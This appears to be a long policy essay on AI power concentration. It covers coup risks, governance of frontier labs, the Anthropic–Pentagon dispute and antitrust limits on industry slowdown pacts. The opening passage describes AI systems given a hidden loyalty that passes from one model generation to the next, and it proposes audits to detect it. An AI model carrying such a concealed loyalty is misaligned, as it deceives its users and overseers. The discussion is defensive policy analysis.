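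A leader could also give AI systems a hidden loyalty, so that they appear to serve their users but would serve him when it mattered. This becomes more dangerous as AI takes over the work of building AI, because one generation of models could pass the loyalty to the next with few people there to notice. Armies and ministries might then buy the models without knowing about the loyalty. Davidson and his co-authors want outside experts to audit models and how developers train them, and security strong enough that no insider can alter a model alone.

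Governments could also buy from several developers. Suppose each developer has a 5% chance of having planted a loyalty, independently of the others. Buying from four instead of one cuts the chance that every system is compromised from 5% to less than one in 100,000. But it raises the chance that at least one supplier's systems are compromised from 5% to about 19%. Using several suppliers is therefore safer if a coup needs most of the army, or if the honest systems would resist it. It may be more dangerous if a small force is enough. (In 1969 about seventy officers overthrew the king of Libya.)

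Finally, a few people could have exclusive access to systems that are extremely good at planning, cyberattacks, weapons design or persuasion, and might use this advantage before anyone else knew it existed. To reduce this risk, the paper recommends telling outsiders what new models can do, giving several independent groups access to them, and monitoring how people inside the company, including the most senior, use them.

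None of this shows that such a coup is likely. The argument depends on AI being able to replace most soldiers and officials, or outwit those who remain, and on institutions adopting such AI without adequate controls. Armies are often slow to adopt new technology. But the safeguards should be easier to agree on now, while nobody knows whom they will restrain.

### Rules that models follow

Developers have written some of these safeguards into their published rules for model behaviour. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude forbids the model to help any person or group seize extreme and illegitimate power over society, even if Anthropic requests it. The document asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that such seizures have historically needed. To judge whether power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether someone is gaining it by a fair process, whether courts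 or elections can still check it, and whether it depends on concealment.

OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, is less direct. In it, OpenAI promises not to let anyone use its models to undermine human autonomy or erode participation in civic life.

Each company can change its own rules without outside approval. A model's behaviour comes from its training, not directly from a document, so an executive who can order new training could obtain a version without the prohibition. Anthropic says that its constitution covers its general-purpose models and that some specialised models do not fully fit it. The rules therefore protect better against a customer or a junior employee than against the person in charge. They would restrain that person more if any change needed an independent body's approval and if outside auditors confirmed that the models used inside the company followed the published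 rules.

### Who can remove the person in charge

The five frontier developers differ greatly in who could dismiss their leaders:

| Company | Who controls the board | Who could remove its head |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A trust elects four of seven directors; the co-founders have the largest say over the other three | The board, which the trust can change |
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation appoints and removes the directors | The board, which the Foundation can change |
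| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, with over 60% of the votes | In practice, only Zuckerberg |
| SpaceX, which owns xAI | Elon Musk | In practice, only Musk |
| Alphabet, which owns Google | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, with a little over half of the votes | The board, which the two founders can change together |

Anthropic has the most elaborate arrangement. It created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, to keep the pursuit of profit from overriding its public mission. At first, the trust could choose only one of five directors, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Anthropic announced that the trust's appointees became a majority when Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, joined the board. When the company made its stock market debut in November 2026, the trust elected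 four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

The trust cannot dismiss Dario Amodei itself, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. It can only elect and remove directors, who could then dismiss him. The trust's four directors are a bare majority of the seven-member board. If one of them joined the other three in backing Amodei, he would keep his job until the trust replaced that director.

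The seven co-founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the vote on most other matters. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, a majority of the seven decides how to use it, so four founders together can outvote every public shareholder, but no founder can do so alone. The founders cannot choose the trust's directors, and the trust cannot vote on most of the matters the founders decide, which gives each side some protection from the other.

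But the two sides are not entirely separate. Existing trustees select new ones "in consultation with Anthropic", in the company's words, and no outsider elects them. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the company has also used an exemption from stock exchange rules to put Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario's sister, on the committee that nominates directors. The trustees may be independent people, but they have to learn about a problem before they can act on it, and much of what they know must come from the company.

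At OpenAI, the non-profit Foundation can appoint and remove the company's directors regardless of the size of its stake. The Foundation's safety committee can also stop the company from releasing a model. But when OpenAI adopted this structure in October 2025, nearly the same people sat on both boards, including Sam Altman, so the Foundation's directors would mostly be reviewing their own decisions and were unlikely to judge them severely.

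Meta and SpaceX have much weaker internal checks. Zuckerberg can outvote all the other shareholders combined, according to figures in *Who Will Control AI?* (Renta, 2025), an article for the campaign group Americans for Financial Reform. The article also describes how several American states have made it harder for shareholders to sue company leaders. Texas, where Musk moved SpaceX, now lets companies block such suits by anyone who does not own a very large number of shares.

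Founder control can protect a careful leader from impatient investors, but it can also protect a stubborn leader. The Straits Times reports that Meta resisted shareholders' proposals on children's safety for years, and in August 2026 agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about it.

### OpenAI's board crisis

In November 2023, OpenAI's directors tried to use their power over the chief executive, Sam Altman. They sat on the board of the non-profit, had no duty to make money for investors, and could dismiss him by a simple vote. They did so on 17 November, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed Greg Brockman, the company's president, as chairman of the board, and he resigned the same day.

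On Sunday night the board chose a new interim chief executive, Emmett Shear. By Monday morning Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, had offered jobs to Altman and Brockman. Employees then signed a letter threatening to follow them to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated both men and resigned. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed, including Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted to dismiss Altman three days earlier.

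Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Sutskever, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who had voted against him, left the board. A law firm's review later found that the old board had acted within its powers, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

The directors had the legal authority to remove Altman but not enough support to run the company without him. They had told the staff very little about their reasons. Many employees admired him, and TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* points out that they also held shares in a company worth more than $80 billion, and that his dismissal put the value of those shares at risk. No one can say how much each motive mattered.

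Among foragers, levelling usually meant that followers joined together against a leader. OpenAI's employees instead joined together to get Sam Altman reinstated, and their threat to resign defeated the board that was supposed to restrain him. The same threat could have worked against Altman if he had ordered them to do something they found intolerable. Employees can check a leader's power, but whether they do depends on what they believe and what they own, and they may not side with those trying to limit power.

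Anthropic's chief lawyer, Brian Israel, told worried investors and customers that the same thing could not happen there. The trust probably has a stronger legal position against shareholders than OpenAI's board had. But Microsoft had no vote on OpenAI's board and still put pressure on its directors by offering the staff jobs. Amazon and Google each hold Anthropic shares worth more than $100 billion, according to The Tech Portal, and the company has promised to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing power and infrastructure. Staff, investors and suppliers could all put pressure on the trust's directors without outvoting them. The board committees that the White House Accord requires would face the same problem if they gave an order that nobody wanted to carry out.

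### When employees matter less

A walkout threatens a company only if it needs the people who leave. Suppose 95% of employees resign and AI continues to do its share of the work. If people did all the work, the company loses 95% of its output. If they did half, it loses about 48%, and if they did a tenth, it loses less than 10%. In that last case, a chief executive might accept the resignations.

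This calculation leaves out the possibility that the remaining human work is indispensable. If only ten engineers understood how to train the next model, they could stop the company even if AI did 99% of the other work. But a leader would then have to satisfy only those ten, which is much easier than keeping the loyalty of 770 people. Anthropic's rapid hiring suggests that developers have not reached this stage yet.

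Automation would also make it harder for employees to rescue a leader. A board that could run the company with AI would have less to fear from a letter like the one in 2023. As employees lose influence, more depends on who has the legal right to give the AI systems orders, and on whether the systems obey that person or whoever controls the computers. This might strengthen the trust at Anthropic, and it would strengthen the founders of Meta and SpaceX, who already have the most power at those companies.

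### A refusal that the Pentagon punished

On the day of Anthropic's stock market debut, Amodei promised that the company would "not bend to either business or political pressure", as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports. Anthropic's voting structure protects it fairly well from shareholders, but not from a government, which can be both a customer and a regulator.

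In February, Anthropic had a contract worth up to $200 million with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Anthropic allowed many military uses of Claude but refused two, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose.

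Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes the main dates from a court's opinion. On 24 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Amodei and gave him until the 27th to accept. Anthropic refused on the 26th. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth called the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Hegseth made the label formal on 3 March, and three days later the Pentagon ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

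Losing the contract would not have hurt Anthropic much, since $200 million is little more than one day's revenue at the rate it reached that summer. The label was far more threatening because it also required military contractors to cut ties with the company. The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklisting* (2026) reports that Anthropic's executives said the label could cost billions of dollars, and that no American company had publicly received it before. Days earlier, Hegseth had also proposed using the Defense Production Act, which can compel companies to supply the government, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. That proposal seems to conflict with the label, since it treated Claude as essential to national security while the label treated it as a threat.

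The Pentagon nevertheless had a serious argument that private companies should not be able to constrain military action. Voters can replace a government, but most of them have no say in who runs Anthropic. A company that could veto military operations would itself hold a worrying amount of power.

Anthropic replied that AI was not reliable enough to control weapons on its own and that domestic surveillance violated people's rights. Amodei also argued that the law had not kept up. American agencies can legally buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine these records into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life. "Any lawful purpose" is a weak limit if the law still relies on nobody having time to read all the files. Congress could settle the questions about weapons and surveillance with more authority than a supplier's contract, but it had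 not done so.

### Whether other developers backed Anthropic

OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon hours after the government punished Anthropic, according to Texas Public Radio's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). xAI had reportedly accepted the "all lawful uses" standard earlier that week.

Altman had said that OpenAI shared Anthropic's two limits, and OpenAI publicly opposed the supply-chain label and asked the Pentagon to offer every developer the same terms. It said its contract also prevented mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. But the contract allowed use for all lawful purposes, and its limit on weapons relied partly on existing law and the Pentagon's own policies, which the government can change. After criticism, OpenAI added more explicit wording on surveillance within days, and Altman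 admitted that the original deal had looked opportunistic.

Employees gave Anthropic clearer support. Months before the July letter on pacing, hundreds of people at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter asking their own leaders to refuse the same two uses. In March more than thirty employees of the two companies, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, signed a court brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit in a personal capacity. Microsoft also filed a brief, as a company.

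An earlier employee protest changed what Google did for several years without limiting what the Pentagon could buy. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google decided not to renew the contract. But other contractors carried on the work, and in 2025 Google dropped its published promise not to build AI for weapons.

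Suppose the best model is worth 100 to a government and the second best is worth 95. If the government excludes the company that makes the best one, it loses only 5 as long as the other company will sell, but 100 if both refuse. A developer that steps in therefore greatly reduces what the government loses by punishing the one that refused, as Cologne would have done for Bruges by breaking the embargo. OpenAI had not promised to refuse. Still, developers had a good opportunity to support one another's limits, and the companies mostly protested while continuing to sell.

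### What the courts made of it

Anthropic sued under two laws, with opposite results. On 27 August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, called the government's measures "illegal and baseless" and found that it had retaliated against the company for its public criticism. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, but said it could not use a law about sabotage by an "adversary" to punish a critic.

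On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld a second label by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law behind this label covers risks from "any person". The majority held that the supplier need not have hostile intent. It also concluded that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) says the government's evidence included a case in which Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency. The dissenting judge thought that this law, too, required malice. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reported in mid-November that Anthropic had challenged the decision.

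If the decision stands, other developers will have more reason to give in to the government. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government could use the law against any domestic supplier whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. CCIA, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, calls the ruling troubling in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

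The decision may also affect the safeguards against coups. The majority reasoned that Claude's training could constrain military operations even if Anthropic had no access to the model after delivery. A model trained to refuse to help with a coup might constrain operations in the same sense, so a government could cite that refusal as a reason to exclude it. The government's lawyers had argued that AI models are too large and opaque for the Pentagon to evaluate like ordinary hardware. That worry is reasonable, because a buyer who cannot examine a model properly cannot rule out a hidden loyalty to its maker.

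Congress could reduce the conflict by requiring military AI to refuse clearly illegal orders, as soldiers must, and by letting independent inspectors test whether it does. Because the law would require these refusals, a developer would not have to defend them alone against its own customer.

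## Competition law and the risk of a cartel

AI developers that promise one another to slow down face a legal problem that states signing a treaty do not, because competition law generally forbids rival companies to agree to compete less. The same law is the main public check on companies that dominate a market, so it could protect people from a dominant AI developer, but it could also stop developers from restraining one another.

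### What the law does about a dominant company

In the United States, both rules come from the Sherman Act of 1890. Section 2 forbids a company from gaining or keeping a monopoly by shutting out rivals. Merely having a monopoly is legal, so a developer that reached a decisive lead purely through better research might break no competition law.

Cases under Section 2 are also slow. The Justice Department sued Google over its advertising technology in January 2023, and in April 2025 a judge found that the company had held illegal monopolies. She did not decide on a remedy until September 2026. According to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026), she refused to make Google sell its advertising exchange and instead ordered it to connect with rival systems and let publishers move their data, under six years of supervision. An AI developer whose capability doubled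 every year would have become about twelve times as capable during the case.

Merger rules let authorities block a purchase before it happens. Oddly, two developers could legally slow down together if authorities let them merge, but might not be able to if they stayed separate.

### How an American court would judge a slowdown

Section 1 of the Sherman Act covers agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. It does not apply to a company acting alone, so a court would first ask whether the developers had agreed on anything.

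Developers could be found to have conspired without signing a contract. In 1934 the manager of a Texas cinema chain sent eight film distributors the same letter, with all eight names on it, asking them to restrict cinemas that charged very low prices. Most of them complied, and the Supreme Court upheld a finding of conspiracy although nobody had shown that the distributors had talked to one another. But the Court held in 2007 that similar behaviour is not enough by itself. If five developers had each paused training after the Hugging Face attack, they might have been reacting independently to the same news.

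If there was an agreement, the court would apply one of two tests, according to the law firm Holland & Knight. An agreement that only fixes prices, divides up customers or cuts output is automatically illegal, even if it has good effects. If the restriction is part of a useful joint project, the court weighs its effects under the "rule of reason". The plaintiffs must first show that the restriction harms competition, and the companies must then show that it also helps competition. The plaintiffs can still win by showing that a milder restriction would have brought the same benefit.

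An agreement that improves safety does not obviously benefit competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered a society of engineers that forbade its members to bid against one another on price, arguing that cheap engineering would produce dangerous buildings. The Court rejected the argument that competition itself was too dangerous. An AI developer's argument about the dangers of a race would be uncomfortably similar.

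The wording and design of a promise therefore matter a great deal. Holland & Knight contrast an agreement to slow capability development together with an agreement to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. Courts have not yet ruled on such promises between AI developers, but the likely treatment is roughly this:

| What the developers agree to do | Likely treatment |
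|---|---|
| Tell one another about attacks and flaws in their models | Usually lawful |
| Develop safety tests together, with each deciding when to release its models | Weighing of effects, with a good chance of approval |
| Release no model until it passes a shared test | Weighing of effects, with more doubt if the test keeps out other companies |
| Train no model above a fixed size until a set date | Possibly illegal automatically |

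According to the French technology site Clubic, David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, defends even slowing down, arguing that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output in the long run. If racing produces 100 units a year with a 2% yearly chance of a disaster that ends the industry, the expected output before the disaster is 5,000 units. If a slower pace produces 90 units a year with a 1% chance, the expected output is 9,000. The argument is sound if the numbers are right, but a court would need some reason to believe them, and nobody has measured either probability.

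John Bergmayer, a lawyer at the campaign group Public Knowledge, thinks the developers weakened their position by how they described their plans. In his view, they could have stressed joint safety protocols and treated any delay as a side effect. That approach fits a doctrine that permits a restriction if it is secondary to a legitimate project and reasonably necessary for it. The doctrine would be a poor fit for a pact whose main purpose is delay.

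The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research some protection. Courts must weigh a genuine research venture's effects on competition, and members that have notified the government are liable only for actual damages instead of triple damages. But the Act generally does not protect a promise to hold back one's other research, which pacing would require.

### The carmakers' agreement on exhaust cleaning

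The best precedent for an agreement about technical progress comes from Europe. Between 2009 and 2014, Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group met regularly to discuss a system that cleans diesel exhaust by injecting a fluid called AdBlue. They had the technology to clean the exhaust better than the law required. But a cleaner car would use more fluid, so it would need a bigger tank or more frequent refills. The companies agreed on tank sizes and on how far a car should travel between refills, and told one another how much fluid they expected their cars to use. Each could then be fairly sure that no rival would sell a much cleaner car.

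In July 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million, a total of €875 million (roughly $1 billion). Daimler would have owed about €727 million but paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. This was the first time the Commission had punished a cartel purely for limiting technical development, with no price fixing, and it reduced the fines partly because the question was new.

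The Commission accepted some of the engineers' cooperation: a standard filler neck for the tank, discussions about the quality of the fluid, and joint work on software for dosing it. None of this limited how clean a company could make its cars. A shared method for testing AI models resembles the standard filler neck, but an agreed limit on what the models can do resembles the agreement on tank sizes.

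The analogy is imperfect in a way that helps the developers. The carmakers held back a feature that protected the public, whereas a pacing agreement would hold back capability in order to protect the public. An agreement not to use safety measures would be closer to the carmakers' case. Roger Alford, a former senior official in the US antitrust division, told reporters that rivals who made such an agreement could face a charge of fixing quality, according to Clubic.

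European law also allows some restrictive agreements if they bring real benefits, give consumers a fair share of them, go no further than necessary and leave enough competition in place. Developers could try to meet these conditions, and would at least have a stronger case than the carmakers. But they would have to be careful about how they communicated with each other. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) points out that the Commission can pursue companies for coordinating their conduct or exchanging information even without a formal agreement. A developer that privately told its rivals when its next training run would start might therefore be taking a legal risk, even if none of them had yet promised anything.

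### The request for an exemption

Amodei anticipated the antitrust risk in his September essay, which asked the US government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (Los Angeles Times, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to begin. AI companies later asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

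Mondaq collects the answers of four current and former officials:

- Lina Khan, who led the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) under President Biden, wrote on 14 September that existing law already covered dangerous or defective products and contained no exemption for AI.
- Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's current chairman, said in remarks reported the next day that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging".
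- Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under Biden, said on a podcast published on 19 September that genuine safety work needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it.
- Stanley Woodward, who oversees the division now, offered a meeting to any frontier developer with a specific concern. A report of 21 September said that the department was considering new guidance.

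Appointees of Biden and Trump rarely agree on this much. But Kanter and Woodward were mostly answering an easier question than the one Amodei had raised. Few people think it is illegal to warn a rival about a security flaw. It is much more doubtful that rivals may legally agree to delay training their next models, and a meeting with Woodward would not settle that question.

Companies had better guidance until December 2024, when the two agencies withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The guidelines described "safety zones" in which the agencies would normally leave a joint project alone. *The “Safety” Cartel*, a newsletter article from mid-2026, reports that the agencies asked in February for comments on a replacement and had still not published one after the comment period closed in May.

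Even the old guidelines would probably not have protected an agreement to slow down. Their safety zone for research normally required at least three independent research efforts outside the collaboration. If Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI joined a pact, Meta would be the only one of the five frontier developers outside it. The guidelines' safety zones also excluded agreements that were automatically illegal.

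New guidance issued on 3 December explains how prosecutors will judge a company's internal controls over AI, according to STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026). It does not cover when rivals may cooperate. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published the views of a group of competition experts. Most opposed an exemption but would have welcomed guidance. One pointed out that industries have long used safety as an excuse for standards that limit competition.

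### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). They accuse the companies of agreeing to improve their products more slowly, and want triple damages and a court order to stop (Levine, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*). They hope to represent other paying subscribers across the country.

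Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that this complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and press reports. Most cartel cases depend instead on secret emails or a member who confesses. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the replies of Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis as acceptance. They also cite the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk, which may discourage other companies from asking permission first.

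The public replies seem a weak basis for the case, since they committed nobody to a slower schedule. The private contacts may matter more. The plaintiffs allege that a working group of company representatives had met regularly since July, and Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed on 15 September that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. It would help the companies if these talks covered only safety tests, but talks about training dates would be much harder to defend.

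The plaintiffs must also show that somebody lost money. They say that subscribers pay the same price for a product that improves more slowly, but they concede that no effect on products is visible yet. Damages could still be large. If 30 million subscribers pay $20 a month, and a jury decides that a year of slower progress made the service worth 5% less, the loss would be $360 million, which the court would triple to $1.08 billion. The court could require any one of the companies to pay the whole amount.

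Huamani's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they also accept that companies may ask Congress or the White House for regulation. So the case is about who may decide on a slowdown, and the plaintiffs do not claim that the danger is imaginary.

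In October, SpaceXAI was trying to leave the joint case and arbitrate its part privately, which the plaintiffs opposed (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). A judge refused to separate SpaceXAI from the other defendants, according to *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 16 November 2026). The ruling was procedural and did not decide whether anyone had broken the law. The court has scheduled a first case conference for 23 December.

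Even an unsuccessful lawsuit makes restraint less attractive, because only companies that promise to hold back risk facing one. In the earlier two-developer example, legal costs of 0.5 per period would reduce the payoff from mutual restraint from 3 to 2.5. The minimum discount factor needed to sustain restraint would rise from 0.5 to 0.625. At d = 0.9, the chance of winning everything in a period of cheating above which restraint would fail would drop from about 9.4% to about 6.4%.

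### Would pacing protect the leaders?

Ferguson's phrase "moat-digging" refers to a serious objection, that established companies may welcome rules that are expensive to follow because new competitors cannot afford them. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, develops this objection, arguing that frontier developers spend enormous sums on training because they fear being overtaken, and that an agreement to slow down would let them spend less without that fear. The article compares this with the National Recovery Administration of the 1930s, through which the US government helped industries organise themselves into cartels.

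It also compares outside evaluators with the published rates that American railways once sought. When every railway could see what the others charged, none could secretly offer customers a discount. This is a good point, and it raises a problem for anyone who wants developers to keep their promises, because inspections that would expose a developer's secret training run could also expose a company that was secretly making a better product for its customers.

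Saving money on training makes a pact to slow down look more suspicious, but it also makes the pact easier to keep, since a developer that saves money by holding back has less reason to cheat. Developers that would gain from slowing down may still be sincere in their worry about safety, but because they would gain, their word should not be enough to establish it.

The dispute also concerns open models. *The American Conservative* reports that Hugging Face could not use certain Claude models to investigate the July attack, because their safeguards block many questions about cybersecurity, and used an open Chinese model instead. A pact that made such models harder to obtain would strengthen the companies behind the closed ones. *China Daily*, a Chinese state newspaper, also appeared to view the proposal as a plan to keep others out. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google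 face antitrust lawsuit* quotes the newspaper's description of a "club" that had drafted its membership rules before announcing the guest list.

The usual reply is that rules can apply only to the largest developers. Tam, in *United States*, describes state laws that take this approach and several federal bills that Congress has not passed. California's heaviest duties apply only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Anthropic takes in that much about every three days, while a new company could grow for years before reaching the threshold. If a regulator set the limits and could change them, the leading developers would also be unable to write rules for their own benefit.

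That answers the complaint about small companies fairly well. It helps a strong challenger less, because the same limits would apply just as it got close enough to threaten the leaders. Big companies can also lobby the regulator. But the objection is much stronger against a private pact with an exemption, since members could decide who could join and what everyone had to do, as some merchant guilds did. A public rule with a size threshold and an expiry date would give companies far less opportunity to do this.

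### Shares that link the developers

Some frontier developers own stakes in their competitors. Google and Amazon both build models, and each owns part of Anthropic. Amazon's stake added $16.8 billion to its earnings in the first quarter of 2026. Microsoft, which also develops models, owns about 27% of OpenAI, with rights to its technology until 2032 and a share of its revenue until 2030, according to *The “Safety” Cartel*.

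These stakes can weaken competition without any agreement. If Google owned 10% of Anthropic, taking a customer worth $100 of profit from Anthropic would cost Google $10 through its shares. Google would still want the customer, but slightly less. In the repeated game, this would reduce the gain from cheating and so help both companies keep a promise. It would also give Google less reason to challenge Anthropic if Anthropic became too powerful.

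Competition law has so far done little about such links. In October 2025, ChatGPT subscribers sued Microsoft over an agreement that made OpenAI rely on Microsoft's computing power. The *Bryant et al v Microsoft Corporation complaint* (2025) describes Microsoft as a direct competitor of OpenAI that restricted it, which raised prices. A judge dismissed the competition claim but refused to send the dispute to arbitration (Law360, *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*).

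### What developers could legally do

Developers that want to slow down have four main routes, which permit very different things:

| Route | What it would permit | What would remain risky |
|---|---|---|
| A letter from the Justice Department | The particular plan that the developers described, as long as the department does not change its mind | Lawsuits by customers and states |
| A statute | Joint limits on speed, if Congress chose to allow them | Action by the European Commission and other foreign authorities |
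| Government-run talks | Giving officials information and asking them to set limits | Private deals between the developers |
| Unilateral action | A delay of any length, for any reason | Offering the delay in exchange for a rival's |

In a business review letter, the Justice Department tells companies whether it currently intends to sue over a plan. Such a letter would suit plans for shared safety tests or reports of dangerous capabilities. The closest parallel is a 2014 statement in which the department and the FTC said that sharing technical information about cyberattacks was unlikely to break antitrust law. According to Mondaq, this reasoning probably does not extend to the pace of development or the timing of releases.

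A statute could go furthest, but hardly any of the Chamber's experts wanted one. It might also outlast the danger that justified it.

Companies that join government-run talks can still break competition law, because an official's approval does not by itself make an agreement legal. In 1940 the Supreme Court ruled against oil companies that had bought up surplus petrol to keep prices from falling, and said that officials' tacit approval would have given them no immunity. The Defense Production Act protects some agreements that the government itself organises for national defence, and officials used that protection for medical supplies in 2020. Extending it to a slowdown in AI development would be difficult, especially under a president who has called the danger from AI a hoax. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an exemption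 a ruse but still favour structured talks on safety.

Anthropic acted unilaterally when it postponed its next model in November. Reciprocity is more difficult because a developer must also say that it will keep waiting if its rivals do. In 2004 the head of Valassis, an American company that printed newspaper inserts, told investors on a public call that the company would stop undercutting its only major rival if the rival responded in kind. The FTC treated this as an invitation to collude, although the rival had not accepted. A conditional commitment about training dates could look much the same.

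Developers can therefore build much of what a mutual promise would need, including common tests, incident reports and outside inspection, under current law. A limit on the speed of development would carry much less legal risk for them if a legislature or regulator imposed it.

### How long cartels last

Cartels are the best-measured case of mutual restraint between rival companies. Their members face the same temptation to cheat as the two developers in the earlier example, and no court will enforce an illegal cartel's promises.

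Levenstein and Suslow (2006), in *What Determines Cartel Success?*, reviewed many studies of legal and illegal cartels. The cartels lasted about five years on average, but that was not a typical lifespan, because many collapsed very quickly while others lasted ten years or more.

This is moderately encouraging for a slowdown. Amodei thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and plenty of cartels have lasted that long. But many have not, and people setting up a pact could not easily tell whether theirs would.

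Cheating destroyed cartels less often than the simple theory implies. Levenstein and Suslow found that new competitors and changing conditions caused more trouble. When demand or technology changed, members had to renegotiate their shares, and their quarrels often set off price wars. Cartels did better if they had an organisation that could adjust the terms. The citric acid producers of the early 1990s, for instance, reported their monthly sales to one another, and a company that had sold more than its quota was supposed to buy from one that had sold less.

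In a later study of international cartels, *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2011), the same two economists found that cartels with a plan for compensating members were less likely to collapse. Cartels that punished suspected cheats were more likely to collapse, but the punishment may have been a response to a cartel already failing rather than a cause of the failure. Market interest rates had no significant effect on how long cartels lasted, but changes in the companies' own discount rates did, which fits the importance of patience in the repeated game.

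These figures mostly cover cartels that were legal or that somebody exposed, so they leave out the best-hidden ones. Authorities also encourage cartel members to report each other, as Daimler did to escape its fine. Members of a public pact between AI developers would have no secret to report, but plaintiffs could use the pact as evidence against them.

Changing conditions would also make a agreement among AI developers hard to maintain. As training methods improved, developers would have to keep lowering any cap on computing power. Each reduction would reopen the argument about who gives up most, and any company outside the agreement could use the time to catch up.

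## Where commercial competition differs from the settings in which reciprocity worked

Two American industries, nuclear power and chemicals, have used mutual promises to try to improve safety. These promises are closer to what AI developers are discussing than most cartels are, since most cartels restrain their members for profit. The promises seem to have worked much better in nuclear power than in chemicals.

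### Nuclear plants that inspect one another

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Later that year, the American companies that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to make one another's plants safer. According to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), every operator had belonged to it ever since.

INPO works mainly through peer review. It agrees with its members on standards for excellent operation, which are often stricter than the law. A team then visits each plant and compares its practices with those standards. Many team members run reactors elsewhere, and in 2006 the companies lent INPO more than 600 people for short assignments of this kind. The plant's managers get a written report and a numerical score, and INPO later checks whether they have fixed the faults.

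INPO keeps these reports private. If managers ignore one, the head of INPO goes to the company's chief executive and then, if necessary, to its board. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the company, which would make its plants harder to insure. The companies jointly own an insurer that reads INPO's reports when deciding whom to cover. As of 2007, INPO had never suspended a company. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) attributes INPO's success more to blunt private criticism and the involvement of top executives than to penalties.

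The Price-Anderson Act also makes the owners of all American reactors share the cost of a serious accident at any one of them. In the early 2000s, these payments made up most of the roughly $9 billion available for a single accident, according to a statement in *Senate Hearing 107-666*. With about 100 reactors running, carelessness at one plant could have cost the owners of the others up to about $90 million per reactor. The blogger Devanney, a harsh critic of government inspectors, thinks Three Mile Island made the companies realise they were insuring one another.

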